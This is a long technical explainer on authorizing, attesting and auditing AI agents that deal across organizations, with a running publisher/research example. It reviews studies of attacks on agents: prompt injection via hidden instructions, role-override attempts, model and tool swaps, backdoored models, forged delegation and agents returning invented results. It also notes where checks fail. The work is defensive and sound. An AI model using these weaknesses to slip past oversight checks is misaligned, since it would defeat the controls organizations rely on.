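Ordinary code should make all these decisions. If publisher.com's language model made them, research.org could hide instructions to the model in its manifest or stated purpose, just as it could in an Agent Card. Microsoft warns that defences based on prompts "fail silently" when someone puts a fake override command in an email or a tool's output. Its experimental FIDES software labels content as trusted or untrusted, carries the labels through tool calls, and applies fixed rules before a sensitive tool runs.

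A model might also give different answers to the same two manifests, and then the two agents couldn't confirm each other's calculation.

In Siddique's example, a caller with a guest role asks to reset a database, and IATP's code rejects the request before the language model sees it. However, the caller in the sample code declares its own role. Unless the server checks that role against a signed grant, a caller could claim to be an administrator, and the code would let it in every time.

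The research agent can still use its model to identify which permissions a task needs. The model may detect that without `search` the task would require reading the whole collection. It could then suggest a counter-offer or recommend giving up, but the code should stop it from accepting anything wider than the calculated scope.

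## Enforcing, renewing and recording the agreement

Both agents have signed terms that let the research agent read and list public datasets, at most 300 times a minute. If the research agent then requests a private dataset, the signatures don't stop publisher.com's software from sending it. Somoza lists enforcement among ATN's non-goals and describes the protocol as one of four layers, the one that supplies evidence of the agreement. The other layers are contracts and rules, consequences such as lost access or a lawsuit, and software or hardware that blocks a violation as it happens. Somoza compares ATN to the checksums that computers use to detect damaged data so that another layer can respond. A computer can request a damaged packet again, but publisher.com can't undo the release of a confidential interview, so it also needs the layer that blocks violations.

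### Checking every call

That layer is usually a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and the tools or data it uses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that holds the session's signed authorization and checks every call against it. Only the gateway can reach the database, regardless of what the language model writes. Publisher.com could handle each request as follows.

1. The gateway identifies the caller from its credential and looks up the terms for that session. It ignores any identity or role the caller's model writes into the request.
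2. It works out which operation and which dataset the request involves. The tool's name isn't enough, because one `query` tool may reach both public and private data.
3. It checks the action, the dataset and the time, and reserves one request and its cost from what remains of the allowance.
4. It writes a log entry, and refuses the request if the log is unavailable.
5. It forwards the request, then checks the response before releasing it.

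*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues for checking both requests and responses, since a permitted request can return data that the terms exclude. The paper also warns that removing a tool from the list an agent sees doesn't disable the tool, because an agent that guesses its name can still call it.

The reservation in step 3 keeps two simultaneous requests from spending the same money. MasuGate, the prototype in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), locks the allowance until it has decided on a request and recorded the result. It also stores request identifiers, so a request retried after a dropped connection isn't counted twice.

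In the benchmark in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), these checks produced decisions in less than a millisecond, whether or not the software kept a full history of the task.

Publisher.com's gateway can enforce only the terms that concern what publisher.com sends.

| Term | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Actions, datasets, request rate and hours | Publisher.com's gateway |
| No calls to outside services, no subagents | A gateway at research.org |
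| Ceiling on model tokens | The software at research.org that calls the model |
| No data kept | The program at research.org that handles the data |

For the last three rows, publisher.com needs evidence that research.org is running the enforcing software and that the agent can't bypass it, because otherwise it has only research.org's promise. Microsoft's design for calls between organizations applies both sides' policies to each call without a shared policy database, so research.org's gateway can block an outgoing request that publisher.com's gateway would have answered.

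A rule also has to match the call it is meant to stop. Nguyen and Husain's rule against processing a transaction twice looks for the transaction's ID in each database write. Some models left the ID out, so the rule didn't apply. A safer rule would block any such write without an ID.

Publisher.com can enforce one limit on research.org's agent without trusting research.org's gateway. In MAGIQ, Avizeh and colleagues use a hash chain to cap the number of messages an agent can send. The agent starts from a secret value s₀ and hashes it repeatedly:

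s_i = H(s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to n

The agent's owner signs s_n, the final value of a hash chain. The agent reveals s_{n−1} with its first message, s_{n−2} with its second, and so on. Publisher.com hashes each new value and checks that the result matches the previous value. After n messages the agent has no values left, and it can't invent another because nobody can run the hash backwards. The chain limits the total number of messages, but not how fast the agent sends them or what it asks for.

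### Changes after signing

A gateway enforces the terms the two sides agreed on, but an agent may have changed since then, often for innocent reasons.

| Change | How it can happen innocently | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A developer installs a plugin | Comparing the current tools with the approved list |
| An edited prompt | Someone fixes a confusing instruction | A new hash of the prompt |
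| A replaced model | The API company retires a version | A new hash of the weights, or a change in behavior |
| A revoked grant | The project ends early | Asking the issuer whether the grant still stands |

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent approved to write and test code that then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid. Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the agent's tools in the certificate:

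H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(id_i, version_i, h_i, P_i)}))

For each tool i, h_i is a hash of the tool's code and P_i its permissions. As with Agent Cards, "canonical" means a fixed order and format. When the agent asks for access at time t, a verifier computes H(t) from its current tools and allows access only if

H(t) = H_cert

An agent that gains a new tool therefore loses access until someone issues a new certificate. The hash excludes conversations and stored memories because they change constantly. The certificate names the model and its version in a separate field.

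This catches the new browser, but the research agent with the edited system prompt would still match because the certificate has no field for the prompt. A builder should add the prompt's hash. Zhou hashes only the public description of a closed-source tool, so the vendor can rewrite the code without changing the hash. If research.org's own server supplies the current tool list, the list is no more reliable than any other report signed by the host.

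Hashing ten tools took about 5 microseconds in Zhou's tests, and all the checks and logging added about 0.62 milliseconds to a call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. If research.org doesn't want to show publisher.com its full list of tools, a variant of the certificate lets the agent prove that its tools match without revealing them, but verification takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1.

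Renewal takes almost no computing time. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year at under 100 microseconds each, or about a twentieth of a second in total. Review is the main burden, because Zhou also requires a person or organization to approve every change, about two each working day. Zhou suggests approving ranges of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, and renewing certificates automatically. That saves work, but a compromised release numbered 2.4 would fall within the approved range.

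*Anumati* (2026) uses a similar fingerprint of the model, tools and reasoning settings. If there is any difference, the agent must accept the other side's policy again. The paper doesn't settle which changes are important enough to justify this. publisher.com can't tell from a hash whether an edit fixed a typo or removed a safeguard, so it has to treat every difference as important or rely on research.org's reviewer.

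For a model that research.org can reach only through another company's API, Zhou proposes running recorded requests through the declared model again and comparing the answers. If n randomly chosen requests all match, then with confidence 1 − α the share of requests on which the models differ is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 50 requests and 99% confidence, this comes to about 9%. An attacker's model that misbehaves on one request in a hundred would probably still pass. The method also needs a model that gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. With randomness turned down as far as the API allowed, Claude Haiku 4.5's repeated answers matched on 98.7% of characters, but Kimi K2.5's matched on only 16.9%.

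### How long a change can go unseen

The sample provenance document in Somoza's draft is valid for 12 hours, and the longest session the draft recommends is seven days. Publisher.com checks the document when the session opens, and the session doesn't end when the document expires. The longest time a change can go unseen is therefore

document validity + session length = 12 hours + 168 hours = 180 hours

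Suppose research.org's system signs the document at 8:00 a.m. on Monday, and an attacker edits the prompt a minute later. The agent can still present the document at 7:59 p.m. that day and open a session that lasts until 7:59 p.m. the following Monday.

Shorter sessions alone barely help. Even with ten-minute sessions, the agent can present the same document each time, so the total is still 12 hours and 10 minutes unless Publisher.com asks for new evidence. The table assumes that both sides run Intel machines and renew their evidence together, which takes about 2.7 seconds at the speeds measured for attested TLS.

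| Renewal rule | Longest unseen change | Requests in that time, at 300 a minute | Time spent renewing in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour document, seven-day session | 180 hours | 3,240,000 | None |
| New evidence every 12 hours | 12 hours | 216,000 | 38 seconds |
| New evidence every hour | 1 hour | 18,000 | 8 minutes |
| New evidence every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3,000 | 45 minutes |
| New evidence every minute | 1 minute | 300 | 7.6 hours |

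Renewing the agreement every ten minutes seems reasonable for the interviews. Renewal takes less than half a percent of the session, and the agents can keep working while it runs. For public datasets, renewing every 12 hours is plenty.

Somoza also lets the research agent extend the session in a single round trip by citing its last receipt. Publisher.com should accept the extension only with new evidence, or the agent could keep extending the session based on Monday's measurement.

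Newly signed evidence can contain an old measurement. A report that a processor signs a week after loading a program still contains the hash taken at loading, so the component that hashes the prompt has to hash it again before each report. Even then, an attacker who knows the schedule can restore the approved prompt just before each check and switch back to the altered one afterwards.

Frequent local checks reduce the opportunity for this. *ESAU* (2026), a scheme for small connected devices, has each device check its own measurements every two to five seconds and prove itself to a remote server every 30 to 60 minutes. Keylime, an existing attestation system, defaults to a two-second interval. *ESAU* reports finding no practical standard for choosing the interval. For tools, Zhou's hash takes little enough computation to run on every call.

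Publisher.com should test its verifier by sending it an old report. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted stale reports from security chips. The software never passed the report's nonce to the rules used to evaluate the report, so the nonce could not be checked.

For a rare and serious action, such as a payment, publisher.com can ask for evidence about that action alone. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each independent checker signs a statement containing the action's identifier and an expiry time. The agent can't reuse the statement for another action.

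### Withdrawing permission during a session

If research.org's department withdraws its grant, the agent may keep working until its credential expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts the number of unauthorized calls at

agent speed × credential lifetime

After a one-minute credential is revoked, a person who makes one request a second can still make 60 requests with it, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin proposes limiting the credential to a fixed number of calls instead of a fixed time. With a limit of 50, the agent can make at most 50 unauthorized calls at any speed, because it must then ask for a new credential and the issuer refuses. Parakhin's simulation gave these numbers, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how a real deployment would behave.

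With only a call limit, a slow agent could spread 50 calls over 50 days, so Publisher.com should also set an expiry time. An agent making 300 requests a minute would use up a 50-call credential in ten seconds, so the issuer has to be fast and always available.

Publisher.com could instead check a revocation list before each request, but the list may be unchanged either because nobody has revoked anything or because updates have stopped arriving. *OpenAgenet* (2026) therefore requires software to record its last successful update and never to assume that data of unknown age is current.

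If only one of the agent's grants has ended, revoking its certificate would cancel the others too. Suppose a hospital has also authorized the research agent to work on the hospital's own project. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link between two parties, which would end the permissions the agent had only through the department and leave the hospital's grant in place.

Subagents also need a way to find out when their authority has ended. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a parent agent regularly signs proof that it is still active, and its subagents lose their authority when the proofs stop. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds that an agent can hold valid authority that it shouldn't currently use. If the research agent fails a security check, its subagents' permissions could shrink immediately, before anyone decides whether to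 revoke them.

Stopping a task halfway can also do harm. *Anumati* raises the possibility of letting an agent finish its current task but start no new ones. That might suit a booking with one step left, but a suspect agent that is reading interviews should stop immediately.

### Passing work to a third agent

Suppose some of the interviews are in Finnish, and the research agent plans to use a translation company's agent to translate them. If publisher.com's terms allow subagents, they also specify whether a subagent inherits the agreed scope (`same_scope`) or needs a new handshake (`fresh_handshake_required`).

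After a new handshake with the research agent, research.org has the translation company's documents and a receipt, but the draft has no rule for passing them to publisher.com. A builder can add a third arrangement, in which the translation agent completes the exchange with publisher.com and collects the interviews itself.

| | Inherited scope | New handshake with research.org | New handshake with publisher.com |
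|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the translation agent | Nobody has to | Research.org | Publisher.com |
| What the translation company signs | Nothing | A receipt held by research.org | A receipt held by publisher.com |
| What publisher.com can verify | Research.org's acceptance of the terms | The same, unless research.org forwards the new receipt | The translation agent's identity, grants and evidence |

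Inherited scope is fine for subagents that research.org runs on the same measured platform. If another company's agent will handle confidential data, publisher.com should insist on its own handshake with that agent. If that isn't practical, publisher.com can ask research.org for the new receipt and documents and check that the terms are no wider than publisher.com's own. The receipt and documents would show that the translation company accepted the terms, but not whether its agent has since sent the interviews elsewhere.

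*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets four conditions for calls between organizations:

- Each request proves who is calling and names the intended recipient.
- Each agent passes on less authority than it has, rather than a copy.
- The recipient applies its own policy.
- Auditors can link the records without seeing more than they need.

`same_scope` fails the condition on authority because the translation agent needs only a few texts but gets access to every dataset in the agreement.

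The recipient may also need to know where a request began. Nguyen and Husain let a request from an outside organization read data but never write it, even after several agents have passed the request along. In their testbed, a single program monitors every step. Between real organizations, each agent would have to pass on a signed token showing the request's origin, and they leave implementing those tokens to a real deployment.

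An agent that can't be verified also weakens checks on every agent after it. Zhou proves that if nobody can verify how one agent produced its output, checking the next agent shows only that it handled its input correctly. For example, Research.org could prove that its summary follows from the translation without knowing whether the translation follows from the interviews. A missing record limits an audit in the same way.

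### Receipts and transparency logs

When the handshake ends, publisher.com signs a receipt containing the terms and research.org countersigns it. Neither side can then deny agreeing to the terms, and the hashes in the receipt identify which version of each document each side presented. If research.org never countersigns, publisher.com has only its own record of the agreement.

Even two signatures don't prove when the parties signed, because the parties could agree to backdate a receipt. They can establish the time by publishing the receipt in a transparency log, a list that anyone can check and that can't be changed without detection. ATN uses SCITT, the IETF's design for such logs, whose architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026.

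The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a receipt is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hashes needed to recompute the root, about 20 for a log of a million entries. Changing any entry would change the root. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent witnesses check that each new root extends the last one before signing it.

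The log shows that somebody submitted a statement by a certain time. The statement may be false, and whoever submitted it may have left out other statements.

A builder should change two details in Somoza's example. First, the log that the receipt points to, at `scitt.research.org`, needs outside witnesses because one of the two parties presumably runs it. Second, the signed receipt contains the address of its own log entry, but the draft submits receipts to the log after the session has begun. Either the log has to reserve an address in advance, or the address should go outside the signed part.

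### Recording each action

The ATN receipt covers the whole session, while Mih's draft on bilateral attestation produces a record for each important action in four steps. Suppose research.org asks for 40 interviews.

1. *Request attestation.* Research.org signs a request that names publisher.com and includes a hash of the request, a nonce, the time and a deadline.
2. *Constraint evaluation.* Publisher.com verifies which organization signed, then applies fixed rules at the point where the action would take effect, such as the database.
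3. *Action attestation.* Publisher.com signs a record containing the request's hash, the result of every rule and the outcome. The outcome is one of eight: executed, blocked, denied, timeout, errored, deferred, expired or escalated. Each request gets at most one such record.
4. *Acknowledgment.* Each side signs that it received the other's attestation. This doesn't mean that it agrees, and it can dispute the outcome in a later record.

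The action attestation also contains a hash of the complete set of rules, including their settings. Mih calls this pinning. If the limit was 50 interviews and publisher.com refused to send 40, it can't later claim that the limit was 30. An auditor with the pinned rules can also see whether publisher.com left out an inconvenient result. Mih recommends, but doesn't require, a hash of the data used to apply the rules. Without it, publisher.com could later give a different count of the interviews research.org had already received that day.

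Refusals go through the same four moves. An acknowledged refusal helps publisher.com show an auditor that its gateway works, and it prevents research.org from later claiming that its request went unanswered. A series of refusals also lets publisher.com prove that research.org keeps asking for things it isn't allowed to have.

If publisher.com doesn't sign, research.org keeps its own half of the record with one of three markers:

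- `delivery_unconfirmed`: the request may never have arrived.
- `counterparty_timeout`: it arrived, but publisher.com didn't sign before the deadline.
- `countersign_refused`: publisher.com received it and refused to sign.

Mih keeps these separate from a refusal of the action itself, which publisher.com would have signed. Research.org can publish its half in a log as evidence that it tried, but it could also sign a request, never send it, and publish it as a timeout. To rule this out, someone else has to confirm delivery. Mih allows for a relay that forwards the messages without reading them and signs delivery receipts, and recommends that the recipient's gateway sign those too. If the parties use neither, the timeout marker is only research.org's own claim.

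Mih's draft isn't ready to implement. It is an individual submission to the IETF, last updated on 19 July 2026, and it expires on 20 January 2027. It doesn't yet define message formats, so two developers who followed it would probably produce incompatible software. The exchange would also be excessive for routine reading. At 300 requests a minute, two attestations and two acknowledgments per request would total 1,200 signed messages a minute. Mih intends the exchange for consequential actions, such as a purchase or the release of confidential data.

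### Proving what the agents did

The records described so far prove different things, depending on who signed them.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Countersigned receipt | Both sides agreed to these terms | Whether either side kept to them |
| Research.org's own log | Research.org made these entries | Whether they are true or complete |
| Publisher.com's signed record of a request | What publisher.com says it received and sent | What research.org did with the data |
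| Mih's exchange | What research.org asked for, and what publisher.com says it did | Whether publisher.com's account is true |

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a stricter standard called agent nonrepudiation. The parties choose which actions count, such as tool calls and messages. Each of these actions must have a log entry showing which agent acted, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. Any later change to an entry must be detectable. An ordinary signed log doesn't meet this standard, because software can act without writing an entry. A gateway that refuses to act when it can't write to the log comes much closer, provided the agent can't bypass it.

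Even a hash-chained log doesn't expose the removal of the most recent entries, because the shortened chain is still consistent. Research.org and publisher.com can fix this by regularly exchanging or publishing the latest hash.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving a call should write the record, because a compromised agent can falsify its own record. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, publisher.com would sign a receipt with hashes of the request and response, encrypt it for research.org, and put it in a public log. The encryption key comes from research.org's signed authorization token, so the agent can't substitute a different reader. Research.org can then find out what its agent did without relying on the agent's log.

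This helps research.org more than publisher.com. If the agent later sends the interviews to an analytics company, that company's receipt goes to research.org, encrypted so that publisher.com can't read it. A company that colludes with research.org's staff can leave the receipt out, and copying a file within research.org produces no receipt. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Publisher.com could give them a reason by dealing only with partners that issue receipts.

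### What a public log reveals

An ATN receipt names both agents and lists the terms and purpose of the session. A competitor reading the log could learn which publishers research.org uses, which datasets it wants and when a project started. Somoza forbids personal data in receipts and recommends opaque identifiers, but readers of the log can still link sessions that use the same identifier. Log operators and witnesses can also see how often two parties deal with each other. Somoza suggests using several witnesses so that no single one sees everything.

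Encryption doesn't hide usage patterns either. Sello encrypts the details of each call but leaves the service's key identifier and a hash of the agent's token readable, so an observer can count how often a token's holder uses each service. Mih identifies the same risk, that someone could reconstruct an organization's client list, and lists the remedy as still to be determined.

The two organizations can reveal much less by keeping the receipts private and publishing only hashes, each computed with a random salt. In a dispute, either side can produce the receipt and salt and show that they match the hash in the log. To also hide the number of sessions, publisher.com could combine a day's receipts from all its partners into one hash tree and publish only the root. The log would then prove the day of each receipt but not the minute, which is probably precise enough for a disagreement over how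 long research.org kept the interviews.

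## Testing whether the scheme stops attacks

You can't tell from a specification whether a scheme will stop an attacker. The broadest test so far is Nguyen and Husain's experiment on ATI. They simulated a federation of eight organizations, ran 14 attacks against it, and switched on ATI's checks one layer at a time to see what each layer added.

### The ATI experiment

The simulated organizations resemble universities. Each has agents for admissions, financial aid, the registrar and advising, plus a liaison that deals with other organizations. In one attack, the first organization's liaison told the second organization's liaison to mark a student, Sam Rivera, as graduated. With no checks, the second organization's agent saved the change. With all the checks on, the request passed the identity, certificate and configuration checks, but code outside the model blocked the write because the request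 came from another organization.

Nguyen and Husain worded each attack in five ways and ran each wording three times on each of five language models, for 75 trials per attack at each step. A panel of five models read the transcripts and voted on whether the attack had failed. A trial counted as contained if one of ATI's checks blocked the attack or the agent's own model refused to go along with it. With no checks, containment was 43%.

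Containment rose to 49% with identity checks, 61% with certificate checks, 76% with configuration checks and 84% with limits on database calls. Only 11 of the attacks went through every step, and containment of those rose from 40% to 80%.

The first ten rows below show containment just before and after Nguyen and Husain added the layer that targets each attack. The last four rows compare containment with no checks and with all checks, because no layer clearly affected those attacks.

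| Attack | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognized authority | Certificate | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Authority vouching for another organization's agent | Certificate | 75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organization | Certificate | 37% | 93% |
| Model replacement | Configuration | 0% | 100% |
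| Tool replacement | Configuration | 81% | 100% |
| System-prompt tampering | Configuration | 27% | 100% |
| Transaction submitted twice | Database limits | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorized delegation | Database limits | 16% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | None | 51% | 52% |
| Agent told to ignore its role | None | 44% | 67% |
| Insider exporting records in bulk | Database limits, in part | 96% | 81% |
| Combining private data from two offices | None (logged only) | 31% | 32% |

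Average containment over the first ten attacks rose from about 38% with no checks to 95% with all checks. Over the last four, it rose from about 56% to 58%. The overall figure of 84% therefore depends heavily on which attacks Nguyen and Husain included, and it would have been much lower if they had included more attacks like prompt injection.

In the prompt injection attack, an agent reads advising notes that contain a hidden instruction. Two of the models never resisted it, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. An operator who tested only the resistant model could conclude that the agent was safe.

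Results for attacks that no layer targets also moved by 10 to 25 points from step to step. Nguyen and Husain treat these shifts as noise, which would account for the apparent decline from 96% to 81% for the insider. Most of the gains in the first ten rows are far larger than these shifts.

The checks did little harm to ordinary work. Agents completed 82 of 90 harmless tasks (91%) without ATI and 83 of 90 (92%) with it. With so few trials, though, ATI could still lower the success rate by several points.

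### What the ATI results leave open

In the model replacement attack, the testbed ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in place of the approved model. The new model did its job normally, so its answers didn't reveal the swap, but the configuration check caught it by comparing the running model's name with the approved one. The jump from 0% to 100% shows that this comparison works when the running configuration is reported honestly. None of the attackers tried to deceive the check, for example by also falsifying the new model's name.

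Some of the attacks are also narrower than their names in the experiment suggest. The "stolen certificate" is a certificate that no member authority signed. Nguyen and Husain argue that a thief with a genuine certificate but no private key would fail, but they didn't measure this. A thief with both would get in until somebody revoked the certificate. The "replay attack" resubmits a transfer that the office has already processed, not a recorded handshake message. ATI stops the compromised partner by refusing to deal with an organization on its revocation list, so someone has to discover the compromise first. The experiment doesn't include an attack that relays evidence from another machine.

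For publisher.com, the largest gap in the tests is that no organization checked another's configuration. The released package lets a receiver do this, but Nguyen and Husain report attack results only for the single-process testbed.

Several smaller problems affect the numbers:

- The tested models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small or old by late 2026. Newer models might refuse more attacks or carry them out more competently. Either would change the starting percentages, but not the results of checks that run in code.
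- Four of the five judges were also among the tested models, so a model could grade its own transcripts. The judges were unanimous on 86% of trials, which limits the damage but doesn't make them independent.
- For the expired certificate, the misused authority and the edited prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the version with no checks and the step that stops the attack. They filled in the other steps by reasoning about how the checks work.
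- Some model calls in the early steps returned empty replies, and the judges may have scored those trials anyway.
- The attack trials covered only two of the six agent frameworks. On the others, Nguyen and Husain ran one harmless task, once each.

The vote was also an odd way to measure some attacks. For example, an evaluator can read the database to check whether Sam Rivera's record changed.

### Why 174 microseconds isn't a handshake time

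ATI's checks take about 174 microseconds for a request with one database call, averaged over 5,000 repetitions on a laptop. Verifying the signature and certificate accounts for 151 of those. Comparing the model and tool takes 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to hash the system prompt.

The 174 microseconds covers only computing time on one machine after everything has arrived, not the time to set up a connection, download documents or get evidence from a processor. A signal in optical fibre travels about 35 km in that time, so a request couldn't reach a server more than about 17 km away and get a reply back.

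*The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) timed real agent handshakes using each protocol's official software and an emulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip. An A2A client took a median of 61 milliseconds to fetch an Agent Card and confirm that it listed the right skill, which requires one round trip. The older version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, took 230 milliseconds over three round trips. The 2026 version took 122 milliseconds over two. These times exclude authentication and connection setup.

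ATN's four messages also make two round trips, so Somoza's untested estimate of 150 to 300 milliseconds for them seems about right given the 122 milliseconds for MCP.

Varshney also found two behaviors that evaluators should look for. One A2A client fetched a card claiming protocol version 99.0.0, which doesn't exist, and completed tasks without a warning. A2A's rules allow this because they leave version checks to the server when each request arrives. A returning client that reused a saved card was ready in 2 milliseconds with no network traffic, but it could check whether the card was still current only by fetching it again.

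### Measurements of other schemes

Zhou tested certificates that contain a hash of the agent's tools. The test system, a research assistant made up of a coordinator and four specialist agents, used real calls to Claude. The software detected all seven attacks, which included adding a tool, altering a tool's code, swapping the model and tampering with the log. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.3%. The checks took about 10 milliseconds of a 60-second run.

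Zhou compared the scheme with no protection, OAuth, and OpenTelemetry (a standard for recording what software does). None of these detected any of the attacks. The comparison is weak because neither OAuth nor OpenTelemetry is designed to detect a new tool or a different model. Testing against another scheme that hashes tools would have been more informative.

The model swap was again undisguised, since the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 and the agent openly used Claude Haiku 4.5. In the hardest of the seven attacks, the certificate and model name were correct, but the agent returned text that the attacker had written. Zhou's software caught this by running the declared model again on the same input after the work had finished, so Publisher.com would have learned that a summary was false only after receiving it.

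Zhou also built three kinds of hidden backdoor into small open models and tried to detect them by replaying prompts. With ten prompts, the test caught about 99% of the altered models. These may have been easy to catch, because their answers matched the original models' answers on only 5.7% of characters on average. In a separate comparison, even answers from different companies' models matched on 11.4%. Zhou acknowledges that an attacker could make a subtler change.

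Publisher.com would also need to know how often the replay test wrongly flags an honest partner. In Zhou's comparison of nine models, the best cutoff for character matching scored 0.572 on Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If that cutoff caught every substitution, it would also wrongly flag about 43% of pairs of answers from the same model. Using many prompts and a more tolerant rule could lower this rate.

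*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) added checks one at a time, as Nguyen and Husain did, but tested them on computer-generated requests without a language model. Across ten sets of 2,000 requests, ordinary access control stopped an average of 70.5% of attack requests. Keeping each request within its own customer account raised this to 74.3%, adding further policy rules raised it to 76.7%, and adding credential and attestation checks raised it to 77.5%.

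That last step adds only 0.8 points because few of the attacks could get past the earlier rules with a bad credential. In the first set, eight of the 1,093 did. To separate the two checks, Ali and colleagues generated requests with a bad credential, an altered program or both. Of the 92 that the policy rules let through, the credential check caught 61, the attestation check caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. This is the clearest measurement so far that each check catches attacks the other misses. The attestation was only simulated, though, and the prototype keeps no list of used identifiers, so an exact copy of an earlier valid request would have passed.

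Ali and colleagues also tested their gateway against prompt injection, using the public benchmark AgentDojo. The gateway lets an agent send things only to destinations named by the user or listed in the organization's directory, and it blocks risky actions the user didn't ask for. It stopped 523 of 588 harmful goals and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. But it doesn't inspect content, so a phishing link sent to a real colleague got through. They replayed the benchmark's reference actions instead of running a live agent, which might have found another route after a refusal.

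*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) examines authority that passes through several agents. In its example, a patient's agent authorizes a claim, a hospital's agent validates it, and an insurer's agent decides whether to pay. The paper's prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. It accepted the other one because it checked the order of the agents in the chain but not whether each grant stayed within the one before. Someone could therefore add permission to approve the payment.

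In a separate test, the hospital's agent had the keys it would normally hold. The agent raised the maximum claim from 120 euros to 9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the altered authorization. The agents protected the authorization with a single shared secret key, so anyone who could check an authorization could also forge one. If the patient's agent had signed the amount with its own private key, the hospital's agent could have checked the signature but not produced a new one.

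| Study | What ran | Attacks stopped or detected | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Two simulated organizations, live models | 84% of trials, over 14 attacks | 83 of 90 tasks completed |
| Zhou | One five-agent system, live models | 7 of 7 | No false alarms in 90 runs |
| Ali and colleagues | Generated requests, no models | 77.5% of attack requests | 4.3% wrongly refused |
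| Donno and colleagues | Four agents in a fixed order | 14 of 15, plus a failure with genuine keys | All 400 valid runs accepted |

These percentages can't be used to rank the schemes, because each team chose its own attacks. None of the four had two organizations exchange hardware evidence between separate machines. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* includes measurements of mutual attestation on real protected hardware, but it covers the connection, not what the agents are allowed to do.

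### What protocol analysis adds

Experiments test only the attacks that someone thought to try. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) instead searched the A2A specification for attacks that work even when everyone follows all its rules, including the optional ones. They used a language model to help turn the text into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then looked for harmful paths through it.

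They found 11 vulnerabilities. For example, an agent can publish a correctly signed card listing skills it doesn't have, receive confidential work and return invented results without causing a protocol error. Conversation identifiers also have no owner, so one logged-in client can add tasks to another's conversation and read what is already there. A test of whether publisher.com's software complies with A2A would not detect either problem.

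Agent protocols other than A2A have this problem too. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) used 11 checks to examine five agent protocols. Of the 45 checks that were applicable and carried out, ten passed and 35 found problems in the specifications. Tests of actual software confirmed 12 of those problems. Many of the problems are missing safeguards rather than broken rules. All five protocols had weaknesses in how completely they keep audit records and in how they protect credentials or registries.

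Formal proofs can cover more than a test suite. *PRA-TLS* uses the Tamarin prover, which considers any number of sessions running at once, and models relay attacks among other threats. But a proof applies only to the system as modeled. Bodea and colleagues modeled Omega's platform attestation and its agent execution separately and assumed a secure channel to the registry. The proofs could miss a flaw in how those parts fit together, so the finished system still needs testing.

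### A test list for an evaluator

An evaluator should start with a fully valid exchange and confirm that it succeeds, because software that refuses everything would otherwise pass every attack test. Each test should then change one thing in that exchange. If publisher.com refuses, the evaluator should switch off the check meant to stop the attack and repeat the test. If the attack still fails, something else was stopping it. A refusal counts as a pass only if it happens before any data leaves and the log records the right reason.

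Tests of checks written in ordinary code need few repetitions. Donno and colleagues ran five attacks 100 times each and every attempt was rejected, but they point out that this doesn't estimate the chance of catching other attacks. Tests of attacks on a language model need many different wordings and need to run on the model the operator will use.

Some tests should give the attacker genuine keys, since the hospital's forgery would never have shown up otherwise. The evaluator should also run the relay test twice, once without the connection's private key and once with a copy of it, because some of the defences Sakurai describes fail only if a private key leaks.

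The replay test has to run through the whole system, because testing a verifier's rules alone could miss some faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* describes one such fault, in which the nonce never reached the rules.

Two developers can also read the same specification differently. Fernandez supplies 73 signed test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct results, so that anyone can check a new implementation against them. Test vectors would also be useful for ATN's rules for combining two manifests.

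In the tests below, publisher.com does the checking, except in the downgrade and receipt tests, where both sides check. For mutual attestation, the evaluator should repeat the tests with the roles reversed.

| Statement | What to try | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | **Substitution:** present a valid certificate for research.org's meeting-room program | Publisher.com refuses because the full name is wrong |
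| Identity | **Expiry:** present an expired certificate, then a copy with a later date written in | Publisher.com refuses both |
| Agent Card | **Substitution:** change the address for sending work, then delete the signature | The client rejects both cards |
| Permission statement | **Drift:** change the definition of `data-read` but keep the name | The permission disappears from the offer |
| Delegation chain | **Substitution:** attach research.org's genuine grant to another organization's agent | Publisher.com refuses the chain |
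| Delegation chain | **Drift:** use the department's real key to add a permission it never had | Publisher.com refuses the added permission |
| Delegation chain | **Expiry:** revoke the grant during a session | Requests fail within the promised time |
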